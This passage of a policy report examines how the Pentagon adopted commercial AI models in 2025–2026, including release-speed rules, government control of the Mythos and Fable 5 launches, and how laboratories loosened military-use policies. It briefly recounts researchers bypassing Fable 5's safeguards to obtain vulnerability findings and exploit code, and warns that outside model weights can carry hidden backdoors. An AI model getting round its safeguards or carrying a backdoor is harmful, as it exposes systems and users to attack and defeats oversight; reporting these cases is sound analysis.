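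Most of these numbers count everyone who has ever logged in. MeriTalk described the 1.7 million as unique users who had joined since the launch, but CNAS called them "active users". Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" is very unlikely, given figures from his own office. CDO Magazine (2026) reported on May 22 that 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts since December, which is about 44 each and roughly 350,000 a day across the whole department. Traffic would have had to more than quadruple in three weeks for 1.5 million people to send even one prompt a day.

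The September figure is better evidence of regular use, because it covers a single week. It is also larger than the number of people who had tried the platform by the end of August. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok probably brought in many of the newcomers, and some may only have been curious. A count taken months later would be more informative.

The share of the workforce is also uncertain. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses the Pentagon's usual total of three million staff, of which 1.7 million is 57 percent. Michael gave a total of 3.5 million, which makes the share 49 percent. CNAS put the share at more than 42 percent, which implies a total of about four million.

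None of the counts measures whether the work improved. By June, 50,000 people, about 3 percent of users, had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list. Michael estimated that a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time might take five. The official who spoke to Vincent said a paid Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which would make the government systems 12 times slower for that work. Each figure is one person's estimate, and neither person described a controlled comparison.

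The official who gave the second estimate complained about missing features, not the age of the models, and urged the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". The Pentagon could follow the 30-day rule for every new model and still leave such users far behind the public, because much of a model's value comes from the tools around it. Michael described the effort as catching up to "what's basic in the commercial world".

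### Release speed against testing

Hegseth justified the faster schedule by writing that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Alignment is the match between a model's behavior and what its makers and users intend. He listed security authorizations and "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate. Michael's office was to establish a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the authority to waive any requirement not set by statute.

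There is a reasonable case for giving the military new models quickly. If a review lasts two years, the model that passes it may well be less capable, and sometimes less reliable, than the one the public is using by then. Slow approval can also push staff toward personal accounts, which the Pentagon does not control. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) argued that the United States could plausibly leapfrog China by learning, integrating and replacing failed systems faster. But it also named the 30-day parity rule as one of three ways the strategy could fail. Another was forced data sharing, which gives spies and hackers more to attack if security engineering does not keep up.

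Defense One (2026) criticized the six-page strategy for omitting any mention of ethical use and casting suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. Lugo and Davis found a more practical gap in the existing rules by tracing an imaginary AI program and a conventional software program through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The official guidance handled modular design and general cybersecurity consistently, but it had weak instructions or none on how to govern training data, trace which model produced a result, decide when to retrain and manage a decline in performance. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but program offices have to interpret those documents on their own. Because the AI program was imaginary, the exercise can identify gaps in the guidance but not how often they affect real programs.

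Lugo and Davis also warn that weights from an outside developer can carry hidden backdoors into a military system. The 30-day rule gives officials less time to look for these backdoors even as the number of models to inspect goes up.

Congress limits how far the Pentagon can go. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's Naval Postgraduate School paper for program managers, discusses the 30-day requirement alongside binding provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive those provisions, but it can waive tests required only by the department's own instructions, which include its test and evaluation policy.

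Michael responded to worries about error by saying there is "risk in everything". He said that GenAI.mil has guardrails and written policies, and he compared its rules to those for a web browser, which staff can also misuse. The comparison works fairly well for the average department employees he was describing, because someone who asks for a job description can read the result and correct it. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

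It works much less well for other projects under the same strategy, such as Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June to shorten the time between an intelligence discovery and a commander's decision. Michael said that month that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps choose when to strike by weighing the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. An error in that timing could kill friendly troops, and a hurried commander may not catch it.

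The disagreement therefore depends on which checks can be reused. Most of the security work on a hosting environment carries over from one version of a model to the next, which is probably why a Gemini update could take four days. Evidence about the model's behavior has to be gathered again for each version. Evaluators can run a prepared set of test questions within days, but rare failures may surface only after weeks of realistic use, and for targeting and intelligence work somebody also has to write tests that resemble the mission. Hegseth's thirty-day deadline may be ample for a document assistant, but it also applies to systems that advise on strikes, for which it may be too short.

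## Who sets the pace, the laboratories or the state?

An armed force cannot adopt a model before it exists, but commercial release schedules set the pace of military AI adoption only if armed forces would move faster whenever the laboratories did.

Each possible limit should leave different traces:

| If the limit is | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Commercial releases | Military users get each version within weeks of launch, and officials plan around the laboratories' schedules |
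| Security approval | New suppliers wait for months, while updates from approved suppliers arrive in days |
| Data and computing | Units with an approved model get little from it until their records and software connect to it |
| Training and doctrine | Units hold off, or keep to trivial tasks, until they have rules and trained staff |
| State control of releases | Launch dates move at the government's request, and some officials get models before the public |

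Several of these can be true at once, because the limit on a classified network may differ from the limit in an office.

### Hedging across suppliers

In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke as if the laboratories' progress were outside his control. According to Vincent, he told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said US forces would have been worse off if that model had been Gemini or another that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", but he did not say that Claude had fallen behind. His remedy was to buy from several laboratories, which protects the Pentagon against a slow supplier but does not make any laboratory advance faster.

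If four laboratories were equally likely to have the best model in any given month, a force with one supplier would have it a quarter of the time, and a force with three would have it three quarters of the time. The real gain from extra suppliers is smaller, because some laboratories lead more often than others and the second-best model is often good enough. Adding suppliers also takes time, since each has to be put on the network separately. Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, for example, took a long time.

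The Pentagon also wanted to avoid depending on a supplier that would be hard to leave. When it announced its classified agreements on May 1, 2026, it said it was trying to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. The announcement named seven of the eight companies that eventually took part: Amazon Web Services, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX. It came about two months after the break with Anthropic, so fear of another dispute explains the agreements at least as well as fear of falling behind. Michael's remark is better evidence for the pacing claim, because in it he set the dispute aside.

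### Forecasts and briefings in the 2025 contracts

The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 also suggest that the Pentagon expected the laboratories to set the pace. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

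All four agreements have an information-sharing provision, under which the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance, current and likely uses, and "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". They also agreed to comment on the department's plans for adopting AI and to take part in tabletop exercises. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI.

Another provision covers "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the laboratories predict the dangers of their own future products. The stated reason is that the laboratories have a clear view of "the next wave" of developments and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise", a phrase defense planners normally use for an enemy move that nobody foresaw. The department would have much less need for such warnings if it controlled the development schedule.

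The Pentagon also shares information with the laboratories. It may give them test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", and its plans for future adoption. Developers tend to improve what they can measure, so a laboratory with a good test of a skill such as intelligence analysis could work on that skill earlier than it would have for its commercial customers. The Pentagon may therefore influence what the models become good at, even if it has little say over when they are ready.

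The documents show what the companies agreed to do, but not how many briefings took place or whether any forecast changed a Pentagon plan. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the laboratories' risk forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have emphasized risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessment instead.

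Her objection also applies to forecasts of progress, since a supplier that predicts rapid improvement gives its customer a reason to buy now. But no outsider knows as much about an unreleased model as the company training it. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by comparing each forecast with what the laboratory later released, and by asking rival laboratories the same questions.

### Mythos and the National Security Agency

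Public launches do not always set the pace of military adoption. In April 2026 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had a model that the public did not. Anthropic had limited its new model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for wider release. It publicly named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using the model. One source said others in the department were using it too. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

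It was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos at that point. Most organizations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses. In June, TechNews' *英媒：Anthropic 告五角大廈卻替美國安局部署網攻 AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had placed six employees inside the NSA to deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, at least 51 days after the NSA gained access to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic kept for selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. The public launch date is therefore a poor guide to when the most sensitive users get a model. Their access depends on when the laboratory finishes training it and whom the laboratory admits.

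Other agencies had to wait for the government itself to decide whether they could use Mythos, which Anthropic was already supplying to others. In mid-April several asked the White House Office of Management and Budget for permission to use the model, and the office replied that it was looking into it, according to *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary on April 17, and both sides called the meeting productive. But in June agency technology leaders were still complaining that they had no clear direction on how to get or use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

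### Government control of releases in June 2026

The strongest evidence against the pacing claim comes from June 2026, when the US government intervened in the release of models by two laboratories.

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' ability to conduct cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold for "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

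The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Secretary Hegseth's rule for military networks gives suppliers 30 days after public release. The order also has a different purpose from Hegseth's rule, as it provides early access for testing, subject to confidentiality and limits on use. An agency that has tested a model still needs permission to use it in its daily work. The NSA is well placed to ask for that permission early because it decides which models the order covers and also uses such models itself.

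Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, three days after launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

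The cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older, weaker models and found that they could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

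On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported in late June that the government's limits had also affected its own users. A measure meant to protect national security thus took a cyber tool away from part of the military's main cyber agency. Different parts of the state wanted different things. Hegseth had ordered faster adoption, the White House and Commerce were restricting releases, and the NSA was a customer caught between them.

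The administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its forthcoming model, to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI complied on June 26. The first group had 20 partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. On July 8, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad one.

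Critics on both the left and the right call this a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse a "voluntary" request two weeks after Commerce had pulled a competitor's models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The executive order explicitly denies creating any licensing requirement, and OpenAI described its restriction as a short-term step to reach a broad release sooner. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects mainly that the president acted in secret and without authority from Congress.

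The rules are hard to judge because outsiders cannot read them. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but was still keeping it secret in mid-October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces give the same critic's view.

This control has been a fairly weak limit on speed so far. It delayed Fable 5 by 19 days and the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by at least 12, while the wait for ChatGPT on the Pentagon's own portal was 203 days. Officials can stop or postpone a launch, but nothing they did in June made a laboratory finish a model sooner. The early-access arrangements could matter more in the long run. When the government lifted its controls, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant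 to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. If other laboratories do the same, some government users will regularly see new models before the public.

### Approval, data and doctrine

Security approval better explains when new suppliers arrive than the release cycle does. ChatGPT and Grok took months to appear on GenAI.mil, although their makers release new versions frequently. Once a supplier is on the platform, as Google was, its release dates can become the limiting factor, though the evidence for this is one official's account of a four-day Gemini update.

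Data and software connections also affect the pace of adoption. The official who told Vincent about working much faster with Claude at home attributed the difference to missing features, which a newer model would not supply. If this experience is typical, office staff would gain more from a connection to their email and files than from getting each new model a month sooner.

Doctrine has slowed adoption less than one might expect. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an opinion essay published by the US National Defense University, that competition with other powers reduces patience for evaluation and debate. In their view, the Pentagon promotes AI at scale while its norms and accountability rules lag behind. They want doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decisions. The essay presents no data, but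 the Maven Smart System supports their argument, since the software reached every combatant command while the Army was still preparing a standard course for its operators.

Units adopted the software before there was doctrine for using it, so the lack of doctrine creates risk more than it slows adoption. It may still limit what forces gain from the models, because a headquarters that adds a chatbot to its old procedures will save little more than typing time.

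### Open weights and in-house models

The Pentagon is unlikely to escape the commercial cycle by training its own general-purpose models, because companies invest far more in AI than it does. The supercomputers it wants to buy would narrow the hardware gap, but training a leading model also takes researchers and data that the laboratories already have. Most military branches also now rely mainly on GenAI.mil, which runs commercial models, rather than on their own platforms.

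Open-weight models are a more realistic alternative. Nvidia, one of the companies in the May agreements, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and the start-up Reflection, which began with coding agents, turned to open models in 2025. With such weights, the Pentagon can keep using a model after its supplier retires it. To get a better model, it still has to improve the old one itself or wait for somebody to publish better weights.

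Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use "version sovereignty" to mean the power to choose when to upgrade, freeze a version or return to an earlier one. They argue that when a force builds its work directly around one supplier's model, the supplier's update schedule dominates unless the contract provides otherwise. They propose a state-owned layer of software between the models and the users. It would route each task to a model, convert the answers to a common format, record what happened and send important decisions to a person. The state could then swap one model for another without rebuilding the rest of the system.

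The argument is conceptual, includes no tests, and promotes the authors' own framework. Events in 2026 support part of it. Six months after the Pentagon began replacing Claude, about a tenth of the classified work had not moved, so even a force that can choose among models may need a long time to switch. But the supplier's schedule did not dominate on the classified networks, because Anthropic could not alter the copies of Claude there.

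The Pentagon has chosen to follow the laboratories more closely than it must. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes rapid delivery of each new release a main criterion for buying models. If the Pentagon valued stability more, it could have kept one well-tested version for a year and accepted being somewhat behind. The laboratories' schedules matter so much partly because the government has instructed officials, by memorandum, to keep up with them.

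### Drones and weapons

Many weapons programs do not use general-purpose models. Project Maven's object-recognition software predates ChatGPT by about five years and is much narrower than a language model. Developers train it on labeled images of particular vehicles or buildings, and its quality depends heavily on how closely those images match battlefield footage.

Model size is another obstacle. A drone may lose its radio link to jamming, so it cannot rely on a model in a distant data center. It also has little power to spare, and a leading general-purpose model is far too large for its onboard chip. OpenAI's classified agreement excludes supplying models for such devices.

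The speed of drone development therefore probably depends on images from the field, sensors, flight tests and production. A new version of ChatGPT changes none of these directly. Drones are still tied to commercial industry through their chips. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose machine-learning software runs on Nvidia processors.

### Which kinds of military AI follow the commercial cycle

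Office assistants for unclassified work follow the laboratories' pace most closely, provided the supplier is already approved for the network. A new version from Google can reach GenAI.mil within days, but a new supplier may wait half a year or more. Staff may notice little difference between versions, because the lack of connections to their other software limits them more.

Language functions inside classified systems such as Maven follow the laboratories' release cycle, but they are updated less often. The Pentagon tests each version before accepting it, and an integrator such as Palantir has to make it work with the rest of the system on the scarce chips available for classified work. A faster release schedule would mostly add versions that the Pentagon skips.

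The state depends on the laboratories for the abilities of its cyber tools, but it does not have to wait for public launches. The NSA had Mythos Preview weeks before the public could use Fable 5. State control is also strongest over cyber tools, since the executive order defines covered models by their cyber abilities and the dispute over Fable 5 concerned its handling of software vulnerabilities.

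Image recognition for targeting, drone guidance and other weapons software mostly develop on a separate schedule from general-purpose models, though these models can speed them up indirectly, for example by helping engineers write code. The 2025 contracts go further, listing "autonomous systems", alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, among the areas where the Pentagon hoped to refine the laboratories' models.

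## How have the laboratories' published rules on military use changed?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four large US laboratories loosened their published limits on military use. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, Anthropic made exceptions for selected government agencies, Meta exempted US national security users from the terms of its Llama models, and Google withdrew a pledge not to build weapons. All four acted before the Pentagon signed its agreements with laboratories in mid-2025. None of them now refuses military customers in general, and their remaining published limits cover particular uses.

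Google's pledge was a statement of principles about what Google itself would and would not build. OpenAI and Anthropic put their limits in usage policies, which restrict customers. A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose access to the model, whereas a company that abandons its own principles mostly risks its reputation and the loyalty of its staff.

### Google

Google made the pledge because its staff protested. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, describes the principles as a response to the outcry.

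Google's 2018 principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, technology likely to cause overall harm, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). They did not ban all military work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the time that the company would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract in 2022, while the pledge was in force.

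On February 4, 2025, Google removed its 2018 list of AI uses it would not pursue. It instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with what users want, its duties to society, and generally accepted norms of human rights and international law. Outsiders could check the old rule by asking whether a product was a weapon, but the new one describes a process, and Google decides whether the oversight is appropriate. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 text but could satisfy the 2025 text.

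Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for "AI leadership" in a complicated geopolitical landscape, according to Fortune (2025).

### OpenAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The second ban also covered military work unrelated to weapons, such as payroll. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed the phrase "military and warfare" but kept the ban on weapons. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI describes that day's revision as an effort to make the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service, and does not mention the military. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies the anthropology of technology, objected in International Business Times UK's *Why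 Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?* that a company cannot contribute to warfighting platforms and honestly claim no part in the development or use of weapons.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation nine months later, on October 24, 2024, the day the White House published a national security memorandum on AI. OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that some national security work fitted its mission. It still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and an internal process would judge each proposed use. Its examples were mild: helping defenders protect computer networks, streamlining translation and logistics, and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

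The weapons ban later became more explicit. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025, prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", and the version in force since November 20, 2026 keeps that wording. Under the current rules, customers also need OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement purpose, and may not automate high-stakes actions in those fields without human review. OpenAI can grant a particular partner an exception to its prohibitions for a stated use and under stated conditions. Such an exception might allow a defense ministry to use ChatGPT to help design a rifle, which members of the public may not do.

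OpenAI judges requests for military use by principles it published in July 2026. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. This excludes, for instance, automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for arrest and the use of AI to fabricate evidence. OpenAI does not exclude offensive military operations as a category, because it thinks the line between offense and defense depends too much on context. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" either, but OpenAI gives closer scrutiny to software that automates large parts of it.

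When OpenAI announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, it listed "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. The rule in the July principles reads differently. People need not decide on every action a system takes, as long as they set the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints in advance. A drone that picks out and attacks tanks within a marked zone for two hours could conceivably pass this test, though it would breach the plain meaning of the February line. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the earlier restrictions consistent with the principles. The Pentagon agreement also bars OpenAI's models from drones and other devices in the field, so the difference matters more for future partnerships than for that one.

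### Anthropic

Anthropic started with one of the stricter policies. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned using Claude to design, market, distribute or use weapons or other systems meant to injure or kill. Businesses could not use it for "battlefield management applications", and police forces could use it for little beyond office work and searches for missing persons.

In June 2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions to its rules that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. It kept its bans on disinformation, weapons design and use, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low grade on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capabilities. The later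 terms for Claude Gov loosened the restrictions further.

By February 2026, Anthropic was defending its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in a dispute with the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of any person's life. He accepted that partially autonomous weapons are vital and that fully autonomous ones may prove so. He opposed fully autonomous weapons for now, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to select and engage targets alone, but also because the oversight he wanted did not yet exist.

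Anthropic kept both limits when Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it supported "all lawful uses of AI for national security" apart from the two it prohibited. Its rules for the Pentagon were still far less restrictive than its rules for the public.

The public rule has since become more detailed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, prohibits customers from developing or testing weapons, arming drones, or writing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It still prohibits battlefield management, now under its surveillance rules. Anthropic can, however, sign contracts with government customers that adapt the restrictions to their mission and legal powers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. This clause explains how Claude could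 run inside the Maven Smart System, which helps staff manage a battlefield, while the public policy forbade that use.

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the November changes clarified existing rules. Customers needed new examples of what the rules meant because the company had seen new patterns of misuse in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations, and because Claude was doing longer and more independent work.

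Small differences in wording can change which kinds of surveillance a policy allows. Gizmodo cited a report that Anthropic's policy had fewer exceptions than its competitors'. OpenAI's terms at the time restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might not cover monitoring that a court or agency had authorized. OpenAI now forbids collecting or monitoring private information without the authorization of those concerned, which closes that gap for ordinary customers, but approved government partners can still negotiate exceptions.

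### Meta, xAI and the cloud companies

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a license whose usage terms prohibit military, warfare and espionage applications. In November 2024 it exempted US defense and intelligence agencies and their contractors, and in September 2025 it extended the exemption to more allies, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The ban still applied to all other users. The 2024 exemption came days after reports that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted an older Llama model. Because anyone could already ignore the license, the ban had mainly held back armed forces that intended to comply with it.

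Other open-weight developers often publish no such rule. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 106 had a usage policy, and 61.4 percent came under permissive licenses, which leave little legal room for restrictions on use. The researchers class Nvidia's open license as permissive. Nvidia has agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so a command that runs its openly licensed models may face no published limit on military use. Chae and colleagues consider a usage policy easier to enforce if the license includes it, as Meta's does, than if it sits on a separate web page.

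xAI had no military ban to remove. Its 2025 policy prohibited critical harm to human life and the development of weapons of mass destruction, but it contained no general rule against military customers. Of the companies the Pentagon chose in July 2025, xAI therefore had the least to change.

Many agencies reach models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, so a buyer may have to follow the cloud company's terms as well as the laboratory's. Anthropic's policy expressly covers customers who get Claude through cloud providers and resellers. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own terms, so a Pentagon office using them on Microsoft's cloud has never been bound by OpenAI's public policy alone.

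### The changes in order

| Company and date | Rule before | Rule after | Stated reason | Nearest contract or political event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | No published limit | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Responsible development of AI | Staff protest over Project Maven; Google lets the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No weapons development and no "military and warfare" use | No weapons development | Clearer and more specific guidance | No major defense contract until June 2025 |
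| Anthropic, June 2024 | No exceptions for government | Selected agencies may analyze foreign intelligence | Needs and legal powers of government users | Claude enters Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military use of Llama | US national security users exempt, and later more allies | Security of the US and its allies | US presidential election; reports of Chinese military research with Llama |
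| Google, February 2025 | The 2018 list | Human oversight and respect for international law, with no list | Global competition; democracies should lead | President Trump's inauguration 15 days earlier |
| OpenAI, July to November 2026 | Weapons ban, plus three red lines for the Pentagon | Weapons ban, with approval and published principles for national security users | Changes in capabilities, safeguards and threats | Classified agreement with the Pentagon in February |
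| Anthropic, November 2026 | Weapons ban in fewer words | Ban names targeting, fire control and armed drones | Clarification; new patterns of misuse | Pentagon is replacing Claude on classified networks |

The 2024 and early 2025 changes all loosened the rules on military use. The 2026 revisions mostly specify conditions, and each company keeps the power to decide which governments qualify for exceptions.

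### Staff protests since 2018

Employees have not repeated their success of 2018. When Google dropped its pledge in 2025, some staff objected, and a group at Google DeepMind in London sought union representation partly over military work, but Google did not restore it.

Microsoft employees protested through 2025 against the company's business with the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. That September it disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It credited the reporting, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed. The case shows that a company can enforce a rule against a military customer when someone else supplies the evidence.

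In late February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within days. The Intercept (2026) criticized the company for releasing only snippets of the contract and expecting the public to take the rest on trust. On March 2, after widespread criticism, OpenAI published additional language on domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal soon afterwards, but the agreement stayed in place.

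OpenAI later gave its staff a formal part in writing the July principles through listening sessions across the company. It also brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give an independent view. It is unclear how much the sessions changed the text. In April, hundreds of Google employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, and that month Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow it.

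The results probably differed partly because the protesters asked for different things. In 2018 Google could satisfy them by letting one pilot contract lapse. By 2026 several laboratories were competing for the same customer, and a company that withdrew could expect a rival to take its place. Staff could still win tighter wording, which was easier for their employers to accept than losing a customer.

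### What explains the changes?

The early changes are consistent with a revenue motive. Google dropped its pledge 160 days before the Pentagon announced its award, and OpenAI removed its military ban about 17 months before its own award. But a company has to permit military work before it can sell any, so the rule changes would have come first whatever the motive. The guaranteed money was also small at first, about $2 million in OpenAI's case, though expected future sales may have mattered more. Revenue does much less to explain why Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, which put its Pentagon business at risk. Amodei also wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though that is the company's own figure.

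The sequence of policy changes fits rivalry better. OpenAI moved in January 2024, Anthropic in June, Meta in November and Google in February 2025. After each step, the remaining companies had more to lose by holding out. The same spacing could result if all four were responding to growing official interest in their models, so the dates don't prove rivalry. The clearest sign of it came in February 2026, when OpenAI reached its agreement one day after Amodei published his refusal. Even then, OpenAI competed on strictness as well as willingness, advertising "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified use. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every laboratory.

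Political pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain the first three changes, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made them while Joe Biden was president. Biden's government also encouraged national security work, as the October 2024 memorandum shows. Google's change looks most like a response to Trump's return. A report in Fortune (2025) noted that it came just weeks after Pichai attended the inauguration. However, the fifteen days between the two events is a short time to rewrite a company's principles, and Google could have begun the work before the election. The pressure became explicit in January 2026, when Hegseth demanded that suppliers accept any lawful use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has since removed the weapons ban from its public policy. The demand concerned contract terms, and the Pentagon had little reason to care what the public may do with ChatGPT.

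Timing is almost useless for testing whether executives changed their minds about national defense, but the companies' language gives some evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI wrote that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". In February 2025 Google's executives wrote that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". Two companies that had reached the same conviction separately would be unlikely to phrase it so similarly. Google may have borrowed the sentence, or both may have drawn on language already common in Washington. Neither possibility means that the belief was insincere. Sacrifices are better evidence of conviction than statements are, and Anthropic made a sacrifice when it refused. But its refusal is evidence of conviction about the two limits, and relaxing its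 other rules required no comparable sacrifice.

Better models partly explain the changes, because a 2018 image classifier or an early chatbot was much less useful to a headquarters than a model that can read thousands of reports. OpenAI cited changes in capabilities as one reason for its July principles. But better models can also lead a company to tighten its rules. Anthropic limited its 2024 exceptions to less dangerous models, and in 2026 it added detail to its public policy partly because Claude had become more independent.

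Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, one of its two remaining prohibitions, should weaken as models become more reliable and oversight improves, and Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research. Its objection to mass surveillance, the other prohibition, should grow stronger, because a more capable model makes it cheaper to assemble a file on every citizen. OpenAI's list of unsupported uses is also provisional, since the company bases it on its "current understanding" of the technology's capabilities, risks and safeguards.

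## What did the signed contracts allow?

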